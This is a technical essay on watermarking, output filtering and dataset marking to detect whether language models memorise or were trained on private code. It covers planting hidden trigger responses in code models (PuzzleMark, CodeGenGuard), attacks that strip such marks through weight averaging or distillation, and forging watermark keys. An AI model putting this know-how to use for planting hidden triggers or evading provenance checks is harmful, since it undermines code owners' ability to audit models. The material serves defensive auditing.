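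Watermarks such as SWEET avoid this damage to correct code by leaving predictable tokens alone. Memorised code is also predictable, so the passage would keep its 60% chance.

A copy with errors can still leak the code. With a watermark bias of 2, the model gets about 1.2 of the 50 tokens wrong on average, compared with 0.5 without a watermark. If it returns to the passage after each error, a reader has nearly all of it. In `late_fee`, a wrong variable name would still reveal the secret, but a wrong digit in the rate would hide it.

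### What strong watermarks did to training text

The main experiment on this question is by Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation*. They applied two watermarks, each at a bias of 10, to five open models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. One was the green-list method, and the other was a variant that keeps one green list throughout. They then measured how much each watermark raised the models' perplexity on passages from Wikipedia and books.

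For Llama-30B and 32-word Wikipedia passages, the variant raised the lowest perplexity to 5.1 times its original value. Perplexity is an average per token, so over 32 tokens the passage becomes more than 10²² times less likely (5.1³²). The ordinary green list raised perplexity by a factor of 4.3, which makes the passage about 10²⁰ times less likely.

These numbers are less reassuring than they look because the models may not have memorised the Wikipedia passages, even though the passages were very likely in the training data. Making a model 10²² times less likely to reproduce a passage does little if it would not have reproduced it anyway. In another test, adding random biases of the same strength without a watermark raised the lowest perplexity to 5.0 times its original value. So the protection came from disturbing the model's predictions, and the hidden signal added nothing.

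A second experiment is closer to a firm's situation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on book excerpts, repeating one 512-word excerpt up to 50 times. They then gave the model the first 100 words of that excerpt and calculated how much the green-list watermark reduced the probability of generating the rest. The table shows the smallest reduction factor in 20 runs, with the larger factors rounded down to a power of ten.

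| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Bias 2 | Bias 5 | Bias 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵⁷ | 10³¹³ | 10⁸⁶⁰ |
| 10 | 10³⁴ | 10²¹³ | 10⁷³¹ |
| 20 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷¹ | 10³⁸⁸ |
| 50 | 4 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁹⁹ |

At a bias of 2, a passage that the model had seen 50 times became only about four times less likely. A mild watermark therefore gives the least protection to the code most at risk, such as a helper function that developers have pasted into 40 files.

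The researchers tested only prose, and no replication on code seems to have appeared. As they strengthened the bias, the quality of freely written text fell more slowly than the chance of reciting training passages, and they suggest that an operator could choose a strength that balances the two. I doubt that this balance exists for code, where one wrong token can break the program. Even at the strengths their designers recommend, the four watermarks that *SynMark* compared on CodeLlama cut the model's pass@1 from 22% to between 2% and 9%.

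Replicating the experiment on code would take little extra work for a firm that has already built an extraction test. The firm would run the test at several watermark biases, count near copies as well as exact ones, and run HumanEval or its own benchmark at each setting. If pass@1 drops sharply before the extraction rate does, the firm can drop the idea.

### Distortion-free watermarks

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues don't expect distortion-free watermarks to prevent copying. The arithmetic supports this, since the model still outputs the 50-token passage 60% of the time, averaged over keys.

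The copies can't be detected either. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) defines the "watermark potential" of a text as 1 minus the average probability of its tokens, which is 0.01 for the 50-token copy. The paper also proves a lower limit on the sum of a detector's two error rates, the share of marked texts it misses and the share of unmarked texts it wrongly flags. A detector that ignores its input has a sum of 1. For the example, the limit is about 0.60, so a detector with very few false alarms must miss about 60% of the model's outputs, the same share that are exact copies.

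Newer theory lowers the entropy requirement but does not remove it. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) constructs an undetectable watermark that survives random substitutions if a constant fraction of the tokens each have about one bit of entropy. Earlier schemes with comparable robustness generally needed more. Our 50-token copy amounts to about 0.7 bits in total (log₂(1/0.6)).

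A firm normally uses one key at a time, however, and under a single key the chance of a copy can be far from the average. Mao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models*, describe a model that gives one token a probability of 0.8. A distortion-free scheme could always choose that token under 80% of keys and never under the other 20%, as Gumbel-max sampling does. Gumbel-max sampling would recite our passage every time under about 60% of keys, and under the rest it would always get at least one token wrong. Even if a firm's key prevents the copy, a slightly different prompt might still produce it.

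The same effect can harm legitimate work. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about facts supplied in the prompt. All six watermarks tested, including SWEET, Gumbel-max and a version of SynthID, lowered the share of correct answers. With the green-list method, numbers and dates suffered most. They attribute part of the loss in accuracy to earlier marked words, which change the text the model is continuing and weaken its attention to the facts. They did not test code, but a developer who pastes `late_fee` into a prompt and asks for a tidier version could plausibly get back a different rate.

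Ye and colleagues removed about 90% of the added errors by exempting factual tokens from the mark and strengthening the model's attention to the facts. If an operator used the same exemption to protect the numbers in code, those numbers would carry no mark.

### The effect on an audit

Watermarks can also interfere with membership inference, which relies on the token probabilities that a watermark changes. With a bias of 10, the probability of a memorised red token can fall from 0.99 to 0.009, which makes a memorised passage look as if the model had not seen it in training.

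Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran five attacks on their five models at that bias. They report that the AUC fell by up to 14.2 points for four of the attacks, although the scores they list for that case, 0.682 and 0.554, are 12.8 points apart. The fifth attack compares the model with a smaller one. Its AUC fell the most, by 16.4 points from 0.705 to 0.541, when the smaller model also had a watermark with a different key. When the smaller model had no watermark, the fall was 4.2 points. On the fine-tuned Llama-7B, three of the attacks lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points, but none of the three had started above 0.60.

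A firm that runs its own model can avoid the problem by switching off the watermark and testing the model's original probabilities. The problem matters more to someone who suspects another company trained on their code and can only query that company's watermarked service.

An auditor who knows the green lists and the bias δ can partly correct for the watermark by dividing the probability of every green token by e^δ before scoring the passage. This improved one of the attacks in 95% of cases. The largest gain was 4.8 points, which raised the AUC from 0.592 to 0.640, almost back to the 0.643 of the unwatermarked model.

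The correction assumes that the bias rescales the probabilities by a similar amount at each step, which is not true for strongly memorised text. A green token at 0.99 stays near 0.99 after the bias, and dividing by e¹⁰ turns it into about 0.00005. An auditor who can see the probabilities of the whole vocabulary can recover the original ones exactly by dividing all the green ones by e^δ and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. Few outsiders will have that access, and the researchers conclude that a copyright audit may need either an unwatermarked model or the details of the watermarking scheme.

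### What a detected mark proves

A detected output watermark is evidence that software with the secret key generated the text. If only the firm has the key, the text probably came from the firm's model. But the text could be a new test script that a customer was entitled to publish, because the assistant watermarks its output whether or not it contains private code. Private code that the model reproduces from memory is among the outputs least likely to carry the watermark.

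A file can contain both watermarked text and copied private code. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 200-token prose passages averaged 159.5 green tokens. Adding our 50-token copy, with 25 green tokens, would bring the total to 184.5 out of 250 and the z-score to about 7.5. The detector would correctly attribute the file to the model, but the score would not show that part of it was private. The watermark may also be forged. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an attacker can estimate a secret key from a few samples and then generate marked text.

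A multi-bit watermark also carries a number, which can identify the account that requested the text. *MCGMark*, by Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024), hides a 24-bit user number in code to trace people who use a model to write malware. It succeeded in about 85% of cases within a 400-token limit. The researchers state that it can't prevent a model from generating harmful code, and it can't prevent a model from generating private code either. As *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, explains, the length of the message depends on the entropy of the content, so an account number needs more free choices than a simple mark.

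*SynMark* carries only 8 bits, enough to distinguish 256 accounts, and recovered 80% to 89% of the bits from unedited code. If errors in different bits were independent, all 8 would be correct only 17% to 38% of the time. After random rewrites of loops, conditionals and other constructs in one model's code, it recovered 64% of the bits, compared with 50% for guessing.

If a firm uses the decoded number to accuse someone, an unreliable number is worse than none. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, point out that most earlier tests ran the decoder only on text known to be watermarked. A simple decoder returns a number for any text, even unwatermarked text. If a firm has assigned 200 of the 256 possible numbers, a random result will point to a real account 78% of the time. Their scheme lets every token carry evidence about every bit and tests each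 bit for statistical significance, so an investigator can ignore bits with too little evidence.

The risk of a false accusation is especially high with verbatim copies. The decoded number depends only on the text and the key, so a copied passage gives the same number whoever leaked it. The firm should run the decoder on its own original file before accusing anyone. If the original gives the same account number, the number is not evidence against that account.

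Much of this does not apply to watermarks that edit the finished code. MATRIX and the 24-bit scheme in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) could mark a recited function and, if each account had its own number, show who received it. `late_fee` is too short for this, but a recited 300-line module might not be. The mark would not keep the rate from leaving the firm, but it would help the firm trace the leak afterwards.

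### Matching output against private code

The firm has its private code, so it can search the model's output for that code directly. The software stores every run of, say, 20 tokens in the private repositories and checks each new run of 20 against them as the model writes. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, describes a version that uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. When a run matches, the software regenerates tokens until there is no match.

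At about ten tokens a line, the 13 million lines in IBM's larger repository contain about 130 million runs. A Bloom filter for them needs less than half a gigabyte of memory to keep false matches to one in a million lookups.

Matching handles the case that defeats a watermark, because verbatim copies are the easiest for it to find, however certain the model was. It works before anyone receives the code and changes the model's probabilities only when there is a match.

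It can miss copies with small changes. The 2022 paper *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* examined GitHub Copilot's filter at the time, which blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with a training example. The filter missed copies with renamed variables and other superficial changes. It would also have missed an exact copy of `late_fee`, which is only 86 characters long.

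A firm can shorten the run to catch short functions, but it will then block standard imports and common loops. Leaving out runs that also occur in public code would remove many of these false alarms. Replacing every variable name with a placeholder in both the index and the output would catch simple renaming. Neither step catches the version of `late_fee` that moves the rate into a dictionary. For a few valuable functions, the firm could use a language model to check whether the output does the same thing, as Meeus and colleagues did in their tests, and it could search all output for constants such as `0.0137`.

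The filter should also check who is asking. Developers need suggestions that resemble the project they are working on, so blocking all private code would make the assistant much less useful. The index can record which project each run came from, so that the filter blocks only runs from projects the user has no permission to read.

A filter can itself leak information. Someone who makes the assistant repeat a chosen snippet and sees it blocked learns that the snippet is probably in the private code, which is what a successful membership inference attack would reveal. Limiting the number of blocked requests per user makes this harder, and so does replacing a blocked suggestion without saying why. The firm must also protect the index, since anyone who obtains it can test as many guesses as they like.

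Matching also helps after a leak. If a suspicious file turns up outside the firm, comparing it with the repositories shows whether it contains private code, which a watermark can't do. Searching the assistant's stored output for the same passage can show which account received it, even if the passage is a verbatim copy with no mark. The stored output contains private code, so it needs the same protection as the repositories.

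A match doesn't show how the model produced the text. The code may have been in the developer's prompt or in files the assistant retrieved, and *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that removing passages from the training data does not always stop a model from completing them word for word. To find out whether the model memorised the passage, the firm still needs an extraction test with the base model and unseen code as controls.

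## Marking private code to prove that a model was trained on it

A firm can search an assistant's output for its private code only on systems it controls. If a former supplier or a competitor has trained its own model on the code, the firm has to prove this by querying that model.

### Why membership inference is weak evidence

The firm could run membership inference on the suspect model. A surprisingly high probability for `late_fee` would be grounds for suspicion, but *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that it would not be proof. A convincing test needs a known false positive rate, meaning how often it would flag a model that never trained on the code. To measure that rate, the firm would have to retrain the suspect's model without the firm's files, but it doesn't have the rest of the training data and usually couldn't afford the training.

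The substitutes for retraining are biased. A common one is to run the same test on code written after the suspect model's training ended, which the model can't have seen. But newer code calls newer versions of libraries, so the model may assign it a lower probability for that reason alone. The older private file would then look like training data by comparison.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often flag records that merely resemble a training record. In their scenario, an auditor presents an attack's result to a judge, and the defendant discredits it by showing how often the attack wrongly flags similar records. A defendant accused of training on private code would have plenty of similar records to use, because a firm's date parser, for example, may be nearly identical to one in a public library.

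Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence instead: long passages that the model recites, canaries chosen at random, and watermarked data. The firm can prepare the last two in advance, in five steps:

1. Mark the code before anyone outside receives it, then run the firm's tests on the marked version.
2. Leave a dated copy of the key, the random choices and the list of marked files with a third party.
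3. Query the suspect model in situations where the mark would show, and in matching situations where it would not.
4. Compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on the marked code.
5. Run the same test on models that can't have trained on the code, including the suspect's public base model if it has one.

Marking the code is awkward for a firm that fears theft. A mark placed only in the copy sent to a supplier is useless if someone steals the main repository, but if the firm marks the main repository, its own developers have to work with the marked code.

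### Letting chance choose the mark

Suppose the firm draws a random nine-digit number and puts it in a file's header. It later ranks all the possible numbers, or a large random sample of them, by the probability the suspect model gives them. If the model never trained on the file, the true number is no more likely to rank high than any other, so the chance that it ranks among the top *k* of |*X*| possible numbers is at most *k*/|*X*|. The firm doesn't need to know anything about the suspect's training data, because the randomness comes from its own draw.

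A trainer could delete such headers with one search. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) hides the random choice in the names of local variables. A code model suggests several plausible names for a variable, the program picks one at random for release, and the owner keeps the full list. Long files can carry several marks. To test a model, the auditor computes the probability it gives to each version of the file and notes the rank of the released one. The released version tends to rank near the top if the model has trained on the file, whereas every rank is equally likely if it has not.

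A single file is weak evidence, so the test sums the ranks of all the marks. If each variable has ten candidate names and the repository has 30 marks, a model that was not trained on the repository would give an average rank of 5.5 and a sum of about 165, with a standard deviation of about 16. For such a model, a sum below about 139 (an average rank of 4.6) would occur by chance 5% of the time. For a 0.1% false positive rate, the sum must be below about 116 (an average rank of 3.9).

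At the 5% limit, RepoMark detected more than 90% of the small repositories that a model had trained on, while the best earlier method detected about 54%. Many individual repositories have only 10 to 50 code files, and RepoMark is designed for that size. The marked code also looked ordinary, with an average perplexity of 1.11 compared with 1.04 for the original code.

RepoMark should change a program's behaviour only if the renaming goes wrong. Its main limitation is that the auditor needs the model's token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for an open model, but most commercial services don't reveal them. Qu and colleagues suggest that a court could order their disclosure.

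The same idea could help find the source of a leak. If the firm gives each supplier a copy with independently drawn names, it can check which supplier's copy the model assigns the highest probability. With 20 suppliers it would run 20 tests, so each would need a limit 20 times stricter to keep the overall risk of a false accusation the same.

### Planting patterns that a model learns

RepoMark tests whether a model has memorized particular files. An older approach plants a pattern in the code that the model should also reproduce in files outside its training data, so the owner only needs to read the model's output.

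*CodeMark* (Sun et al., 2023) plants pairs of code patterns, each of which replaces an equivalent form. In Python, `x = list()` does the same as `x = []`, and `range(0, n)` does the same as `range(n)`. The owner could rewrite the code so that files with the unusual `list()` also have the unusual `range(0, n)`. A model trained on enough of these files learns the link. The owner prompts it with functions that contain `list()`, then with the same functions using `[]`, and compares how often `range(0, n)` follows.

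A pair of rare code forms stands out statistically when the two keep appearing together. Huang and colleagues ran DeCoMa, a program that looks for suspicious pairs, on datasets marked with CodeMark. It flagged about 99% of the marked snippets, but also 38% of the unmarked Python and 34% of the unmarked Java. A trainer who deleted everything it flagged would therefore lose more than a third of the clean data, though a trainer with plenty of code might accept that loss.

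Part of the problem was the code that CodeMark selected. Snippets that contain both patterns tend to be long and complicated, and the detectors flag such code whether or not it is marked. More than 60% of the snippets looked suspicious before marking.

Huang and colleagues designed PuzzleMark to avoid both weaknesses. It leaves out the most complex 35% of snippets, then renames a variable by joining the names of two others. In one example, a function contains the variables `key` and `iterator`, and PuzzleMark renames a third variable, `a`, to `key_iterator`. Every marked snippet follows the same rule, but the resulting name varies, so no fixed pair recurs. The fixed version of the mark always starts from a chosen word such as `key` or `value`. The "universal" version joins the first two variable names in the function.

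To test a model, the owner replaces `iterator` with the meaningless name `unknown_token` and asks for a completion. A marked model writes `key_unknown_token`, which a programmer would rarely write. The owner runs prompts with and without the trigger `key` and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the trigger made no difference.

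Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on more than 400,000 public Python or Java functions, with 1% to 5% of them marked. All 18 tests on marked models gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, and none of the 18 tests on clean models gave a p-value below 0.05. They report a 0% false positive rate, but with only 18 tests the true rate could be as high as 15% (at 95% confidence).

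Although the false-alarm rate was 0%, one clean model had a p-value of 0.249, which is what Fisher's test gives when the target name appears three times in one set of 500 prompts and never in the other. Three more appearances in the same set would have lowered the p-value to 0.03 and counted as a detection. The 5% threshold is therefore too loose for an accusation. An owner can use a far stricter one and still detect marked models, because their p-values were so small.

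The owner can also combine PuzzleMark with the ranking test of Zhang and colleagues by drawing the starting word at random from, say, 1,000 common variable names. A model that was not trained on the marked code has at most a 0.1% chance of responding more strongly to that word than to any of the other 999. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would replace an assumption about how clean models behave with a random draw that the owner can document.

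PuzzleMark had a negligible effect on the models. BLEU, a measure of how closely generated text matches a reference, did not change significantly in any of the 18 comparisons. In 1,000 ordinary completion requests, the universal mark appeared unintentionally in 0.8% of cases in Python and 0.1% in Java. But BLEU doesn't measure whether the marked programs still run, and the variable `a` in the paper's example is a function parameter, which is risky to rename.

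The mark also survived attempts to remove it. DeCoMa flagged fewer than 30% of the marked snippets, a smaller share than it flagged among unmarked Python functions, and tests on models trained on the remaining data still gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Diluting the marked code to 0.1% of the training data, about 400 Python functions, prevented detection of only the universal Python mark.

Dilution matters more to a single firm than to the owner of a large dataset. Huang and colleagues therefore marked one Python project at a time within the full set of 412,178 functions.

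| Project | Functions suitable for marking | Mark starting with `key` | Mark starting with `value` | Universal mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| osmnx | About 100 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.03 | *p* = 1 |
| Spark | About 400 | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 10⁻⁵⁹ | 10⁻²³ |
| pandas | About 1,000 | 10⁻⁹³ | 10⁻⁷⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

A firm with several hundred suitable functions could therefore detect a competitor that fine-tuned on a few hundred thousand functions. These experiments don't cover pre-training, where the same functions would be a far smaller share of a corpus with trillions of tokens. For a project as small as osmnx, RepoMark is the better choice if the owner can get the probabilities.

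Both pattern methods work best on code completion. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) reports that CodeMark's verification rate fell to 50% on code summarisation. CodeMark was also much less effective on code generation, where the prompt is a description in ordinary language with no code pattern to act as a trigger. Huang and colleagues say PuzzleMark has the same limitation. An owner may be able to get round it by pasting an unfinished function into a chat assistant, but this would need testing.

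A trainer could also have a language model rewrite all the stolen code before training. Huang and colleagues consider this too expensive for a whole dataset. That may be true of hundreds of thousands of files, but rewriting one firm's most valuable modules would cost little.

### Rewriting code with a watermarked model

An output watermark can also serve as a dataset watermark. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for green tokens, a trace they call radioactivity.

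"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" reports an experiment in which a watermarked Llama-2 model wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. These were mixed with unmarked pairs in different proportions, and Llama-1-7B was fine-tuned on each mixture. The trace is too weak to show up in an ordinary sample of the fine-tuned model's output. Each green list, the set of tokens the watermark favours, depends on the two preceding tokens, so the model learns a preference only after pairs of tokens that appeared in the marked text. The tester therefore prompts the model with the training questions and scores only the tokens that follow such pairs.

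A tester who has the weights, or can see the model's predictions, can use a stronger method called reading mode. The tester feeds the marked text to the model and checks, at each position, whether the model's top predicted token is green. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the tester scores 10,000 positions. The count expected by chance is 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,250 is only 2.5 percentage points above chance, but its p-value is about 3 in 10 million.

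The result depends heavily on whether the tester has the marked text used in training or only similar text made with the same key.

| Access to the suspect model | Tester has the text that the trainer used | Tester has only similar marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | *p* below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | *p* below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Queries only | *p* below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | *p* below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

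The middle column applies to a firm whose repository has been copied, since the firm has its own code. Its evidence is weaker if the trainer used only part of the repository. But with access to the model's weights and 5% of the training data marked, the p-value was still about 10⁻⁶ when the trainer had used only 1% of the tester's marked text.

The p-values are valid only if the tester scores each combination of tokens once and ignores combinations that already appear in the prompt. Otherwise, a model that copies green tokens from the prompt can appear to have been trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues scored each combination once but still counted those from the prompt, models that had never trained on marked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the query-only test. When they also ignored combinations from the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for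 such models. Both precautions matter even more for repetitive text such as code.

To apply this to private code, the firm would have a watermarked model rewrite its files. In a test by Fernandez and colleagues, such rewriting broke many programs, and the watermark was undetectable in most of the rest. The firm could keep only the rewritten functions that pass its tests, and a mark too faint to detect in one function might still be useful because radioactivity tests combine evidence from a whole repository. But where Python's syntax forces the next token, a marked model and a clean one predict the same token. No one seems to have published a radioactivity test on private code, and until someone does, marks based on variable names look safer.

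The trace can also survive pre-training. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) rewrote three question sets with a watermark, about 500,000 tokens in all. They inserted these repeatedly while training billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens. The p-value for detecting the watermark fell below 10⁻³ once the leaked questions raised a model's score on one set by five points. Models that had not seen the questions gave p-values near 0.5. The questions were in ordinary English, which leaves a rewriting model more freedom than code does.

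### LoRA and a second round of fine-tuning

The more closely a model fits its training data, the clearer the trace. In their 2024 study, Sander and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods by training only on marked data and scoring 10,000 positions. Full fine-tuning gave an average p-value of about 10⁻³², and Q-LoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights at low precision, gave 10⁻¹¹. With full fine-tuning, a learning rate ten times higher lowered the p-value to 10⁻⁵⁸, and a single pass over the data instead of three raised it to 10⁻²¹.

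A company that trains on somebody else's code will often use LoRA because it needs less compute, so an owner should expect the weaker result. The owner can compensate by scoring more text. For a trace of fixed strength, the exponent of the p-value grows roughly in proportion to the number of positions scored, so about 30,000 positions would bring the Q-LoRA result back to 10⁻³². The amount of marked text available limits this, because each combination of tokens counts only once.

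Further training on clean data also weakens the trace without erasing it. In a model whose first fine-tuning set was 10% marked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

### Whether differential privacy hides the mark

A model developer might train with differential privacy to hide its use of someone else's code. Sander and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it, and no published test seems to cover marked code, so the argument here is inferred from how differential privacy works.

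Snippet-level DP limits how much any one marked snippet can affect the model, so a canary that appears only once would be poor evidence that a model trained with DP had seen it. But PuzzleMark can spread one coding habit over 400 functions. By the group-privacy rule, ε = 1 for one snippet becomes ε = 400 for all of them, which is too weak a bound to be useful. The guarantee therefore doesn't prevent the model from learning the habit, just as it doesn't prevent it from learning a logging convention that recurs across many snippets.

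Whether the model learns the naming habit depends on the noise. In the ε = 4 run described earlier, with 15,310 examples, one example could push the weights by at most 17 clipping norms, and the accumulated noise in any direction was about 34. If 400 examples carried the mark and 2% of each one's push went towards the habit, together they would contribute up to 400 × 17 × 0.02 = 136 clipping norms, four times the noise. If only 0.2% went towards the habit, they would contribute up to about 14, and the noise would probably hide it.

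RepoMark chooses each mark separately, so the model has no common habit to learn, but evidence still accumulates across files. In a simpler version, the owner releases one of two variants of each file. If training satisfies ε = 1 for swapping one variant for the other, a tester can identify the released variant at most 73% of the time. Identifying 22 of 30 files correctly would give a p-value of 0.008. Real training would probably leak less than this bound allows, but file-level DP can't rule out a successful test.

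The nearest experiment, in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025), tested whether image models had trained on a particular dataset, with and without DP-SGD at ε = 50. With DP-SGD, the p-value rose from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴ for one model and by a factor of ten or less for the other three. An epsilon of 50 gives almost no formal protection, so these results are weak evidence of whether a mark would remain detectable at ε = 1.

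If the trainer instead treats everything from one owner as a single record, then at ε = 1 and a negligible delta, any test with a 1% false positive rate would catch at most 2.7% of the trainers who used the code, however many files carried marks. The owner would have no proof, but the model could also reveal very little that came only from that owner's code.

### When someone takes the model itself

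A thief who copies a firm's fine-tuned model gets the private code that the model has memorised, and dataset marks in that code may identify the copy. The firm can get a stronger signal by training a secret response into the model. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed such a model watermark for code in *CodeGenGuard*.

The owner trains the model to write a harmless variation of normal code, such as `print(x, flush=False)` instead of `print(x)`, when the prompt begins with a secret string of eight tokens, and to write normal code otherwise. Python treats the two forms the same way. During this training, a second set of LoRA matrices imitates a thief's copy of the model, and the program adjusts the secret string until it works on both the original and the imitation. To check a suspect model, the owner compares how often the unusual form appears with and without the string.

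Yang and colleagues tested four variations on two small models, CodeGen-350M and DeepSeek-Coder-1B, with 100 prompts for each test. The unusual form appeared in 68 to 91 of the 100 outputs with the secret string and in 0 to 19 without it. The largest p-value for this difference was about 10⁻¹⁵. The string had no significant effect on unmarked models. Random strings had no significant effect on marked models at the researchers' 1% threshold, although one gave a p-value of 0.04.

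The mark slightly lowered pass@1 on HumanEval, from 45.9% to 42.6% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 21.5% to 19.4% for CodeGen.

| What the thief does | Result of the ownership test | Cost to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on 100,000 clean functions | Mark survives | A slight drop in pass@1 |
| Trains a copy to match the model's token probabilities | Mark survives in all eight tests | Little or no loss in BLEU |
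| Adds a second mark | Both marks pass | Not reported |
| Deletes every suspicious pattern from the output | Mark survives in three of eight tests | Pass@1 down 15 points for DeepSeek-Coder |
| Averages the weights with those of the unmarked original | Mark lost in both tests | Not reported |
| Trains a copy on the model's generated text | Mark lost in every test | Slightly lower BLEU; about twice as long as copying from probabilities |

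Averaging is the most worrying attack for a firm that fine-tunes a public model, because the thief can download the unmarked original and average it with the stolen model in minutes. The average keeps only half of the fine-tuning, so the thief probably also loses some of what made the model worth stealing. Yang and colleagues found that a trigger made of raw number vectors instead of tokens survived averaging. However, the owner needs direct access to the model to use such a trigger, and a thief who offers the model as an online service won't provide that access.

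If the owner's and the thief's marks both pass the test, the test can't show which came first, but the dated copy that the owner left with a third party can.

### What a p-value is worth in a dispute

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model did not train on the marked data. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* wrongly describes it as an upper limit on the probability that the model did not train on that data. The probability that a particular company is guilty also depends on how plausible the accusation was before the test.

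Suppose a code owner tests a company's model with a method that, like RepoMark, detects 90% of models trained on the marked code and wrongly flags 5% of those that were not. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the company had used the code, a positive result raises it to 67%. If the owner picked the company from a long list and the chance was 1%, a positive result raises it to only 15%. Qu and colleagues note that a US civil case requires a claim to be more likely true than false, so the result might meet that standard in the first case but would not in the second. With the same detection rate and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a positive result in the second case would raise the probability to 90%.

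They compare this evidence to a DNA match, which also comes with a probability of coincidence. In both cases, the calculation leaves out mistakes made in carrying out the test. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁹⁵ presented in court doesn't rule out that somebody tested the wrong model or mixed up the files, and either is far more likely than a coincidence of that size. Having an independent expert repeat the test with the deposited key would probably strengthen the evidence more than a much smaller p-value would.

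The owner also has to report every test it ran. If it checked 20 models at the 5% limit, it should expect one false alarm. Trying several keys until one succeeds also raises the chance of a false alarm. The owner can avoid a dispute over whether it chose the key, prompts and threshold to get a positive result by fixing them before querying the suspect model.

Even a sound result shows only that the model learned from marked code. The defendant may have trained on a copy that somebody else posted online, or may have had permission. Fernandez and colleagues note that watermarks can also reveal documents that an assistant retrieved while answering, so an owner who tests a hosted service should ask whether it searches an index. The owner also needs access logs, contracts and evidence of the path the code took to show where the defendant got it and whether the defendant had permission to use it.

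A firm that shares code under contract can settle much of this in advance. The contract can forbid training on the code, specify the test and threshold that will establish a breach, require the recipient to keep its training records, and give an independent auditor access to the model's token probabilities. The firm doesn't have to reveal which files carry marks, and the recipient knows from the start that the firm can check whether the code was used for training.
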